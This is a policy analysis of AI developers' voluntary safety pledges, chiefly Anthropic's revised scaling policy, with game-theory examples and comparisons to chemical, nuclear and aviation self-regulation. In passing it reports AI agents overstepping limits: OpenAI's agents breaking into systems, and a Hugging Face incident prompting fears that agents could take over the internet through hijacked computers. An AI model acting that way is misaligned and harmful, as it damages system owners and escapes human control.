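### Was it ever a commitment?

In his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on. A promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt the company, so on this view a company that withdraws the promise as that point approaches has done little more than predict its own behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, said he had never believed in the policy.

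Anthropic always reserved the right to amend the policy, and its defenders can point to the exception for rivals. The critics reply that its staff described the policy in much firmer terms. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, dismissing a critic of the original policy by saying that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. He says this helped them justify working there.

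Anthropic had also relaxed smaller rules before. In 2024 it completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month its stronger security standard took effect, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the requirements. Anthropic disclosed both changes and gave reasons, such as that rushing tests makes them worse. Each change may have been sensible, but together they suggest that when Anthropic's practice didn't match a rule, the company was likely to change the rule.

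Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that nobody knows enough about future AI to choose binding commitments wisely. Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how favourable politics and coordination would be by 2026. GovAI compares three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for rivals, but it would have been constantly tempted to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. GovAI prefers the third option, which was to drop the promise, admit this and offer more transparency.

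The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz also thinks withdrawing a commitment openly is more honest than quietly breaking it later. They disagree about how much anyone should rely on the next commitment.

The promise had some effect, since Anthropic built real safeguards to comply with it. It also made it harder for the company to go ahead without them. This pressure apparently led Anthropic to build filters but was not strong enough to make it risk its place among the leading AI developers.

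The argument that a lone pause hands the lead to less careful developers depends on three assumptions: rivals would carry on, they are less careful, and Anthropic's presence at the frontier does more good than its contribution to the race does harm. All three could be true. But any developer that thinks itself more responsible than its rivals can use the same argument, and most probably do think that. The argument also leaves out what others could learn from a pause. GovAI notes that a company giving up revenue would be a credible signal of danger and might prompt collective action, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable while justifying release would not get the same reaction.

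The loosening that GovAI feared from other companies had not obviously appeared by June 2026, though approaching laws may explain that.

### How other frameworks treat rivals

Like Anthropic, other companies have made their safeguards depend on competitors. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, acknowledge the change publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework was less specific, stating that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Meta's commitment to stop can also lapse because of a rival's model, and Meta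 does not have to announce it.

OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's prevents two companies with the same clause from weakening their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other. It does little to limit how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards when the rival has hardly any, because the condition is then easy to meet.

Anthropic's 2026 policy differs from these clauses in its starting point. OpenAI's policy, like Anthropic's earlier one, starts with a high standard and allows the company to lower it if a rival behaves badly. Anthropic now starts with a lower standard and raises it if its rivals behave well or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches could lead to the same safeguards if everyone had perfect information, but in practice nobody knows much about rivals' safeguards. When the evidence is unclear, the starting point applies, so OpenAI's approach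 leads to stronger safeguards than Anthropic's.

### An illustration with two companies

A simple invented game can show when a promise of restraint should work. Two companies each choose between restraint, which means finishing their safeguards before building a stronger model, and racing. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the company making the choice, given its profits, reputation and own exposure to a disaster.

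| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company restrains | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or hold back. If one holds back, the other gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If one races, the other gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. A promise to hold back doesn't change this, because a company that fully believed its rival's promise would still do better by racing.

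Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because an unsafe model would also hurt the company that built it. Let *q* be the chance that the rival restrains itself. On average, restraint is worth

3*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 3*q*,

and racing is worth

2*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*.

Restraint is better when 3*q* > 1 + *q*, or *q* > ½, so a company will restrain itself once it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Promises, past behaviour and outside inspections matter in this case because they can raise *q*.

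A penalty for racing can also change the result. If racing always brings a penalty of 2, its payoff falls from 4 to 2 when the rival shows restraint, and from 1 to −1 when the rival also races. Restraint gives 3 and 0 in those cases, so it is always better. Any certain penalty above 1 would be enough. But if the company had only a 50% chance of being caught, a penalty of 2 would reduce its payoff by just 1 on average, and it would have no reason to prefer restraint.

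Real developers have more than one rival. If a single company racing leaves the restrained ones with 0, *q* becomes the chance that every rival holds back. With seven rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back, that chance is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, and racing is better even when it is worth only 2. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors when all of them have strong safeguards has the same problem, because it depends on every competitor.

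Restraint is also easier to sustain when companies face the choice repeatedly. Suppose that in each round a company gets 3 if both show restraint, 4 if it races alone, and 1 if both race. Both show restraint until one races, after which both race forever. The company that races first gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, restraint is better when 2*d*/(1 − *d*) > 1, or when *d* is greater than ⅓. That condition would be easy to meet if the contest lasted for years. But AI that speeds up its own development might turn a short lead into a permanent one, leaving no later rounds in which to punish the winner.

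### Which payoffs fit the evidence?

Anthropic's decision in February fits both cases, because a company that expects its rivals to race does better by racing whether a lone lead is worth 4 or 2. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Being the sole leader appears to be worth a lot to a company, judging partly by the money at stake and OpenAI's decision to keep its test schedule despite warnings from its staff. But the companies' leaders also say that careless development could be catastrophic, which should reduce what they expect to gain by winning. They may mean it, but people can believe a disaster is possible and still think they would avoid it themselves.

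The leaders' requests are more informative. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow down without some involvement from regulators. They do not seem to think that voluntary promises alone will hold. An exchange of promises would be enough if a lone lead were worth only 2 and the companies trusted one another. The leaders' position therefore fits either a lone lead worth 4, where only a penalty works, or a lead worth 2 among companies that do not trust one another.

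### The September call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 the heads of the leading American developers said publicly that AI development should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face incident made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

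Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they could check safety practices, report incidents and assess how models are trained. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Amodei wrote that "pacing" meant taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

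Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops Grok, backed the Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI development the same day, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Google DeepMind's leadership also backed it. According to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace. By 16 September, however, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) was reporting a split in the industry as a whole.

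The speed of the response shows that each leader was willing to support restraint publicly, and perhaps unwilling to oppose it. That is some evidence of a norm, at least about what a developer should say, but it does not show that any of them would slow down alone. In the game above, both companies prefer a payoff of 3 each to 1 each, even if each would rather race while the other holds back. A company therefore has an interest in calling for everyone to slow down, whether or not it intends to do so itself.

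Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition stood in the way of doing it together. They also reported a costly decision by OpenAI, which said it would hold off on a public share offering that year while it continued its safety work.

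### Access for outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, they also promised to let evaluators publish their findings without editorial control, apart from limited redactions of sensitive or legally privileged material.

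Anthropic began to act on this within days. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

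If this works, companies might not have to take each other's word that they are keeping their promises, which would remove one obstacle to restraint. Evaluators inside several companies could establish whether each one was doing so, and so supply the "strong evidence" about competitors that Anthropic's conditional commitments require. In the game, evaluators would raise *q* when the rival really was restrained and would also raise the chance of catching a company that secretly raced.

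Giving evaluators access means a company gives up some secrecy and staff time, but not its lead, because the evaluators cannot delay a model. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a duty to fix what they find. The article also reports that OpenAI backed a bill that would require embedded evaluators, and that Musk wanted rival companies to test each other's models before release.

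The evaluators' independence is also uncertain. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that AI companies have often paid their reviewers for testing services and hired staff away from them. It recommends that the companies pay into an independent fund instead. Accenture could survive without Anthropic, but it earns money by helping clients deploy AI, so it may not welcome findings that make customers nervous about AI.

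### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its safety reputation to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

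*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cited the February revision, which dropped the unilateral commitments to pause. They also objected to Anthropic presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, and alleged that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories included safety researchers, advocates of open models and people who want AI built as fast as possible. They shared a complaint about Anthropic's conduct and power, but this does not imply that they agree on how careful developers should be. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports about 430 signatories by the following evening, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counts more than 1,000 by 24 November.

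The charge of hypocrisy has some support, because Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise while continuing to compete at the frontier. The word "quietly" is unfair, since the company announced the February revision and explained it at length. The organisers say they single out Anthropic because it uniquely presents itself as a safety company, though its safety framework and practices have scored at or near the top of most comparisons with its competitors. A company that gains from a reputation for restraint can reasonably expect closer scrutiny of that restraint, but the scrutiny gives competitors an incentive to promise less.

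The statement is the clearest case so far of public disapproval of a developer for weakening its commitments. Such disapproval is part of what makes a practice a norm, but here most of it came from academics and campaigners, not from the leading developers. Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, who write for the organisation behind the statement. The price might have been higher without the criticism, and most investors had probably decided before it appeared. Even so, a heavy financial penalty for weakening a safety pledge would likely have shown up in a share offering nine months later.

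Anthropic's fullest answer to this kind of criticism is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which its chief executive published on 30 November (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wrote that a race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, not building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and wrote that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He accepted that staying ahead also speeds up the field, but thought that Anthropic's record justified the strategy and that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

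This explains who might reward a company for better safeguards, which Anthropic's earlier accounts had left open. But the explanation rests on Amodei's own observations and applies best to practices that make a company attractive to work for. Recruits may like a generous safety budget but be less keen to join a company whose models have fallen a year behind, partly because much of their pay may be in its shares.

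Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, raised a different objection in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), written under the name So8res. He was unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one expects to do it more safely than others. But he argued that anyone who does so has a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. GovAI had made a similar point in March, arguing that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei's essay partly did this by outlining possible legislation.

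The essay also announced that Anthropic had voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is closer to the 2023 promise than anything version 3.0 requires, and it gives up sales. But a company that stops releasing models can still train them and use them to build better ones, so it may keep its technical lead. A harder test would come if a competitor released a clearly stronger model while Anthropic was still holding its own back.

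## What did voluntary safety programmes achieve in other industries?

Other industries have run voluntary safety programmes for decades, long enough for researchers to compare members with non-members. For years the American chemical industry's trade association let its members assess themselves and, by its own account, expelled none. The American nuclear industry's programme sends inspectors into members' plants and has the backing of a powerful regulator. The nuclear programme has the better reputation, but researchers have tested the chemical one much more rigorously.

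### The chemical industry's promise

In the early 1980s, Dow Canada measured how people's opinion of it changed with distance from its plants. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) reports that people within six kilometres had specific views about Dow, while those further away judged it by the chemical industry as a whole. Running a plant well did little for Dow's image if another company had an accident.

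The Canadian chemical industry association wrote a one-page statement of principles in 1979. Some members hesitated to sign because their lawyers feared that a judge would use it as a standard of care after an accident. Wildeford expects AI pledges to affect negligence law in the same way. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the association made signing a condition of membership, hoping to regain public trust and prevent restrictive laws. The programme became known as Responsible Care, and the American association launched its own version in 1989.

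The American version had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the codes specified what firms should do but not how much they should achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a firm could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Each firm set its own targets and graded its own progress annually, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the association called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI safety frameworks have a similar design, since each developer sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them.

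### Did members pollute less?

US law requires factories to report their toxic emissions, and King and Lenox used these reports to track 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

Firms that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was 0.045 a year, about a tenth of the standard deviation of annual changes across firms and years (0.397). It was not statistically significant when King and Lenox looked at what happened as individual firms joined or left, but few firms did either, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. King and Lenox were more confident that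 the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

The average non-member's annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while the average Responsible Care member's rose by only about 2 (0.108 − 0.091 = 0.017). The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half over the period, which could have made the programme look successful. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped mainly by drawing critics' attention to the firms outside it.

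Comparing members with non-members can mislead if the firms with the hardest pollution problems are the ones that join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this by using the fact that a firm joins on behalf of all its plants. Suppose local pressure over a plant in New Jersey pushes Dow to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution, so its later record is better evidence of the programme's effect.

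Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing three to four years of reductions. The method assumes that cleaner technology does not spread between a firm's plants. The size of the estimate also depends on the model. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, their earlier working paper, found increases of 7–9% in air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some versions of the analysis. Neither version found that members cut pollution more than other firms.

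King and Lenox suggest that membership might make a firm worse because a shared label works as a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless firms look alike. A careless firm that joins gets some protection from critics and can then spend less on reducing pollution. The same could happen in AI if customers and officials treated every published framework as equally reassuring.

### Accidents and reputation

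The programme did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar approach on 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. Simply matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure implied savings of $180 million a year.

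A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the firm's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms neighbours. A firm therefore has good reason to follow advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks. On this reasoning, voluntary AI frameworks should work best against harms to the developer, such as the theft of a model's weights, and worst against harms to strangers, such as those from a customer's misuse of a model. Self-interest does not guarantee care, though, since OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own systems as well as others.

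It is harder to tell whether Responsible Care restored public trust. King and Lenox report that favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. That decline led to the programme, so it doesn't measure the programme's effect. Later evidence from Europe shows small gains at most. In the early 2000s, Process Engineering's *Chemical reputation improves* reported that the industry's net favourability in Britain had risen by two percentage points, while demands for tougher regulation had grown in several European countries. Advertising may explain some of any improvement. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign group, estimates in *Polling, PR and propaganda* that the American association spent $185 million to shape public opinion between 1952 and 1996.

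There is better evidence that firms became less exposed to one another's mistakes. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical firm's accident did more harm to other firms after a major crisis, and less after the industry set up its self-regulatory institution. Dow had wanted this protection. If members were having fewer accidents, they had earned some of it, but the pollution studies suggest that they had not earned a reputation for being cleaner.

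### When outside checks became compulsory

The American association gradually became stricter. In 1996, according to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, it gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt all the practices and began giving a board committee the names of firms that were falling behind. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure. After the first pollution findings became widely known, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that the association had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added compulsory outside verification of security (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

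From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an outside body, a reform that critics had asked for. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no statistically discernible effect on emissions across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Certification might still have had an effect too small for these studies to detect.

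What the auditors checked may explain the result. Nash describes an earlier, optional verification in which a visiting team checked that a firm had a plan for responding to transport accidents, but not whether the plan would work. If the compulsory version was similar, a firm could pass without changing its emissions. An outside review of an AI company could have the same weakness. Anthropic's annual external check, for instance, covers whether the company followed its procedures, but the company could follow them and still release a dangerous model.

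### Why firms join, and what keeps them honest

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compares voluntary programmes to clubs. A firm could clean up on its own, but the public would have trouble telling it from a firm that only claimed to have done so. Joining a club with strict rules gives the firm a reputation that outsiders recognise and non-members cannot use. This benefit has to exceed the cost of following the rules, or nobody will join. But a member would profit most by enjoying the reputation and ignoring the rules, and if many members do that, the reputation becomes worthless to all of them.

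A company has reason to keep a safeguard when *p* × *r* > *g*, where *p* is the chance that someone discovers a broken rule, *r* is the loss that follows, and *g* is the gain from breaking it. A voluntary programme can raise *p* by auditing its members, and *r* by offering a valuable membership and expelling members that break the rules. A programme without audits or expulsions relies on outsiders to discover broken rules and penalise the companies responsible.

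Potoski and Prakash tested the theory on ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a facility's effect on the environment. A certified facility must review its practices, assign responsibility for them and plan how to correct problems. Setting this up and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. Firms can declare compliance without an audit, but the standard's sponsor strongly encourages outside certification, which an auditor must renew every year.

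The researchers examined 3,709 US facilities, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001, and measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each spent in breach of clean air rules. They estimated how likely each facility was to join the programme, given its size, past violations, inspections and surroundings. They then used that estimate to separate the effect of joining from the effects of the characteristics of the facilities that joined.

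Certified facilities spent 11.4% of the time in breach and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. After adjusting for which facilities choose to join, the estimated reduction was 7.7 percentage points, or about 28 days a year (Potoski and Prakash round it to 25). The standard error is 3.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 52 days. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment, which depends on an accurate model of why facilities join. They tried several other models and still found better compliance among certified facilities.

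They think that audits discourage deliberate cheating and that the management system catches violations due to ignorance. Managers and regulators they interviewed often said that audits discourage cheating, but the data cannot separate the two explanations. It is also unclear why certification seems to have helped here and not in Responsible Care. A management system may be better at preventing missed permits and late reports, which count as breaches of the law, than at reducing emissions. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a later book, Prakash and Potoski's *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, found that ISO 14001 members also pollute less on average. Another possibility is that firms in ISO 14001 chose to be audited, whereas Responsible Care imposed audits on firms that had joined before it required them.

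Government inspectors were involved throughout, and facilities they had inspected more often were more likely to seek certification. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would work if the law were weaker.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's other reactors realised that another accident could end the whole industry, and that same year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund and oversee themselves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls this an unusual step, because the companies also gave INPO ample authority to press any one of them to change.

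INPO sets performance standards and inspects each plant against them, using teams that include experienced staff from other companies. The team's report is frank and confidential. INPO also rates the plant, and the chief executives see one another's ratings at a private meeting. An executive with a poor rating has to face peers whose own businesses depend on that plant avoiding an accident. Claims Journal (2010) attributes INPO's influence to the involvement of these executives and the harsh private reviews, rather than to federal authority, costly penalties or public embarrassment.

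But money and law strengthen the peer pressure. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance covers, the owners of every other reactor must contribute. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to buy insurance. The industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection raises a plant's premiums even if nothing goes wrong.

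The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up INPO's work with its power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. They call the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase from Joseph Rees, whose *Hostages of Each Other* is the main study of INPO. INPO can keep most of its criticism private because companies know that if they ignore it, INPO could take it to the NRC.

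Claims Journal reports that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% of the time in the three years to 2010. This is a large improvement, but it measures reliability, which is related to safety but not the same. The starting year was also unusually bad. The main limitation is that every company joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members as researchers did for Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make this point about concentrated industries. Rees's conclusion that INPO greatly reduced the risk of accidents is therefore a judgement based on close study of one case.

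Two layers of inspection did not catch everything either. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Shortly before, the NRC had given the plant top marks on all 17 performance indicators.

INPO also shows that a programme can influence companies without relying on public trust in them. Its reports are secret, and they are useful partly because staff speak more openly to inspectors who will not publish what they hear. AI companies' frameworks rely more on publicity, and the evaluators now working inside Anthropic are due to publish their assessments. That should give outsiders more reason for trust, but staff may be less open with the evaluators.

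### Aviation

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry consortia have been key to improving safety in both aviation and nuclear power. They think AI bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum could use developers' expertise in the same way without placing excessive burdens on them. Two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, so they do not expect consortia to improve safety alone.

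Aviation's best-known voluntary practice is reporting mistakes. An American pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it confidentially to NASA within ten days will usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The industry, in turn, learns about a hazard before it causes a crash. This protection is valuable only because the regulator could otherwise fine the pilot or suspend their licence. AI staff have had no comparable arrangement, and the OpenAI employees who say they lost their jobs for speaking out about safety would have been better protected under one.

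Aviation and nuclear power are both success stories, so they are limited evidence about voluntary programmes in general. Looking only at these two industries would suggest that self-regulation usually works, while looking only at Responsible Care would suggest the opposite.

### What separates the stronger programmes

| Programme | Who checks | What a careless member risks | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
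| Responsible Care (US), early years | The firm itself | Pressure from other members, and expulsion in theory | More pollution than similar non-members, but fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care (US), from 2005 | Outside certifiers | Failing certification | No detectable change from adding certification |
| ISO 14001 | Usually outside auditors, every year | Losing the certificate | Less time in breach of clean air rules |
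| INPO | Inspectors from the industry's own body | Peer pressure, higher premiums, referral to the regulator | Much higher reliability, with no comparison group |

Four conditions recur in the stronger programmes: members share a reputation or a financial risk, competent people inspect them, they face consequences for carelessness, and a regulator can act if the programme fails. Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King looks back on this research, adds that effective programmes have a forum for changing their rules. The evidence doesn't show the relative importance of these conditions, because INPO meets all of them, but the certification studies suggest that an outside audit achieves little by itself.

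### Do AI companies share a reputation?

Nash observes that the industries with codes of practice mostly sell raw materials to other firms, so the public sees their accidents but not their benefits and treats the companies as interchangeable. Drug makers, whose products people use directly, had a better image and saw no need for a code. AI companies are more like drug makers. People use their chatbots every day, and Morning Consult found trust rising in some brands and falling in others. A developer may therefore hope to gain customers from a rival's accident.

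A serious enough accident could hurt every AI developer by turning lawmakers against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did in nuclear power. The leading developers quickly agreed on a slower pace in September, two months after the Hugging Face incident, which suggests that they see some shared risk. But no law makes Google pay for damage that an OpenAI model causes, whereas every American reactor owner has a financial stake in how the others are run.

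The small number of frontier developers should help a voluntary programme work. King and Lenox draw on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may care enough about a shared benefit to bear more than their share of the cost. INPO has only 27 members. However, those members faced limited competition because government regulated their markets. A Chinese AI developer can offer its model to American customers the day it is released, whereas a Chinese reactor operator cannot sell electricity in Pennsylvania. The nuclear industry did set up an international counterpart to INPO after the Chernobyl disaster (American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, 2026), but its purpose was to share good practice among operators who were mostly not rivals.

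### Inspecting a fast-moving target

INPO inspectors can judge a plant against decades of experience with how good plants run. AI evaluators have much less to judge against, because even the companies cannot always tell whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Models also change much faster than reactors. If an audit of a company's safeguards takes six months, the company may release a more capable model before the audit ends. Evaluators who stay inside the company, as METR's have begun to do, can keep up with this pace better than evaluators who visit once a year.

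King and Lenox could discover that Responsible Care was not reducing pollution only because a law already required members and non-members to publish comparable figures. They thought such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no measure equivalent to pounds of toxic emissions, and Wang and colleagues could score companies only on what each chose to reveal. Shared reporting of incidents, which the Paris Call's signatories have promised to improve, would be a start. However, a count of past incidents is little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

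### Who could punish a careless developer?

Expelling a company from a voluntary programme matters only if the company values its membership. Canada's chemical association asked one company to leave because it was not consulting the public as the programme required, according to Moffet and colleagues, so an association can enforce its rules if it chooses. An AI developer that left the Frontier Model Forum could go on training and selling models as before. Missing the Seoul deadline did not keep Mistral AI out of the Paris Call.

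Antitrust rules also often restrict the penalties an industry body can impose on its members, as King and Lenox note. The Canadian association twice asked its competition authority about Responsible Care and received a favourable opinion each time, so the problem can be overcome. An agreement among the largest AI companies to delay products would probably need closer examination, since customers would lose something they wanted to buy.

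Insurance could provide a penalty that does not depend on rivals, but it works in nuclear power because reactor owners need cover. Insurers would also have to price AI risks, and nobody has accident statistics for the worst ones.

King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to find violations and have no commercial reason to overlook them. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, could act on warnings from INPO, the industry's own safety body, because the NRC already licensed every reactor and had its own safety rules. An evaluator who finds that an AI developer has ignored its framework can publish the finding, and California can now treat the lapse as a breach of the law, although a developer can reduce its chance of a breach by promising less.

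## Do voluntary promises delay regulation or prepare the way for it?

A voluntary promise can help a company avoid a law by persuading people to stop asking for one. Economists call this forestalling regulation. A promise can also give lawmakers a working practice to turn into a legal duty, which is called codification. AI companies' frameworks have clearly led to codification in California, New York and the European Union. The evidence that they have forestalled regulation is weaker, and most of it comes from other industries.

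### How a promise can end a campaign

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how firms might forestall pollution laws. Firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they campaign, both sides lobby, and the government sets a rule that reflects pressure from both.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose a law is worth 10 to citizens and campaigning for it costs them 3. The campaign leaves them with 10 − 3 = 7. If firms voluntarily take a step worth 7, citizens gain nothing more by campaigning and may as well stay at home. If *V* is the worth of the voluntary step, *B* the worth of the law and *C* the cost of the campaign, the step can end the campaign when

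*V* ≥ *B* − *C*.

Firms will offer a voluntary step if it costs them less than the law and lobbying against it combined. If the law would cost them 10 and lobbying 2, a step that costs 7 saves them 5.

Citizens do at least as well as they would have by campaigning, because they save the cost of the campaign. Maxwell and colleagues show in the working version of the article that citizens can do even better. The voluntary step stays in place even if citizens campaign, so they would start from a stronger position. If the campaign would then bring total protection worth 10.5 and cost only 2.5, firms would have to offer protection worth 8 to stop it. This result holds as long as one side's lobbying does not greatly change how effective the other side's lobbying is.

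The cost of campaigning largely determines how much firms have to offer. If it rises from 3 to 8, a voluntary step worth 2 is enough to prevent a campaign. At a cost of 10 or more, citizens will not campaign even if firms do nothing. A very low cost can also end voluntary action, because firms would have to offer nearly as much as the law would and may prefer to fight.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals that were then unregulated. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, after a federal law forced factories to report them publicly. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped by the polluting industries. One extra member per thousand residents was associated with releases about 5% below the average. This fits the idea that firms clean up when they fear a law, though cleaner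 technology or other differences between states could explain part of it. The researchers had no figures from before the reporting law for comparison.

### When the bargain fails citizens

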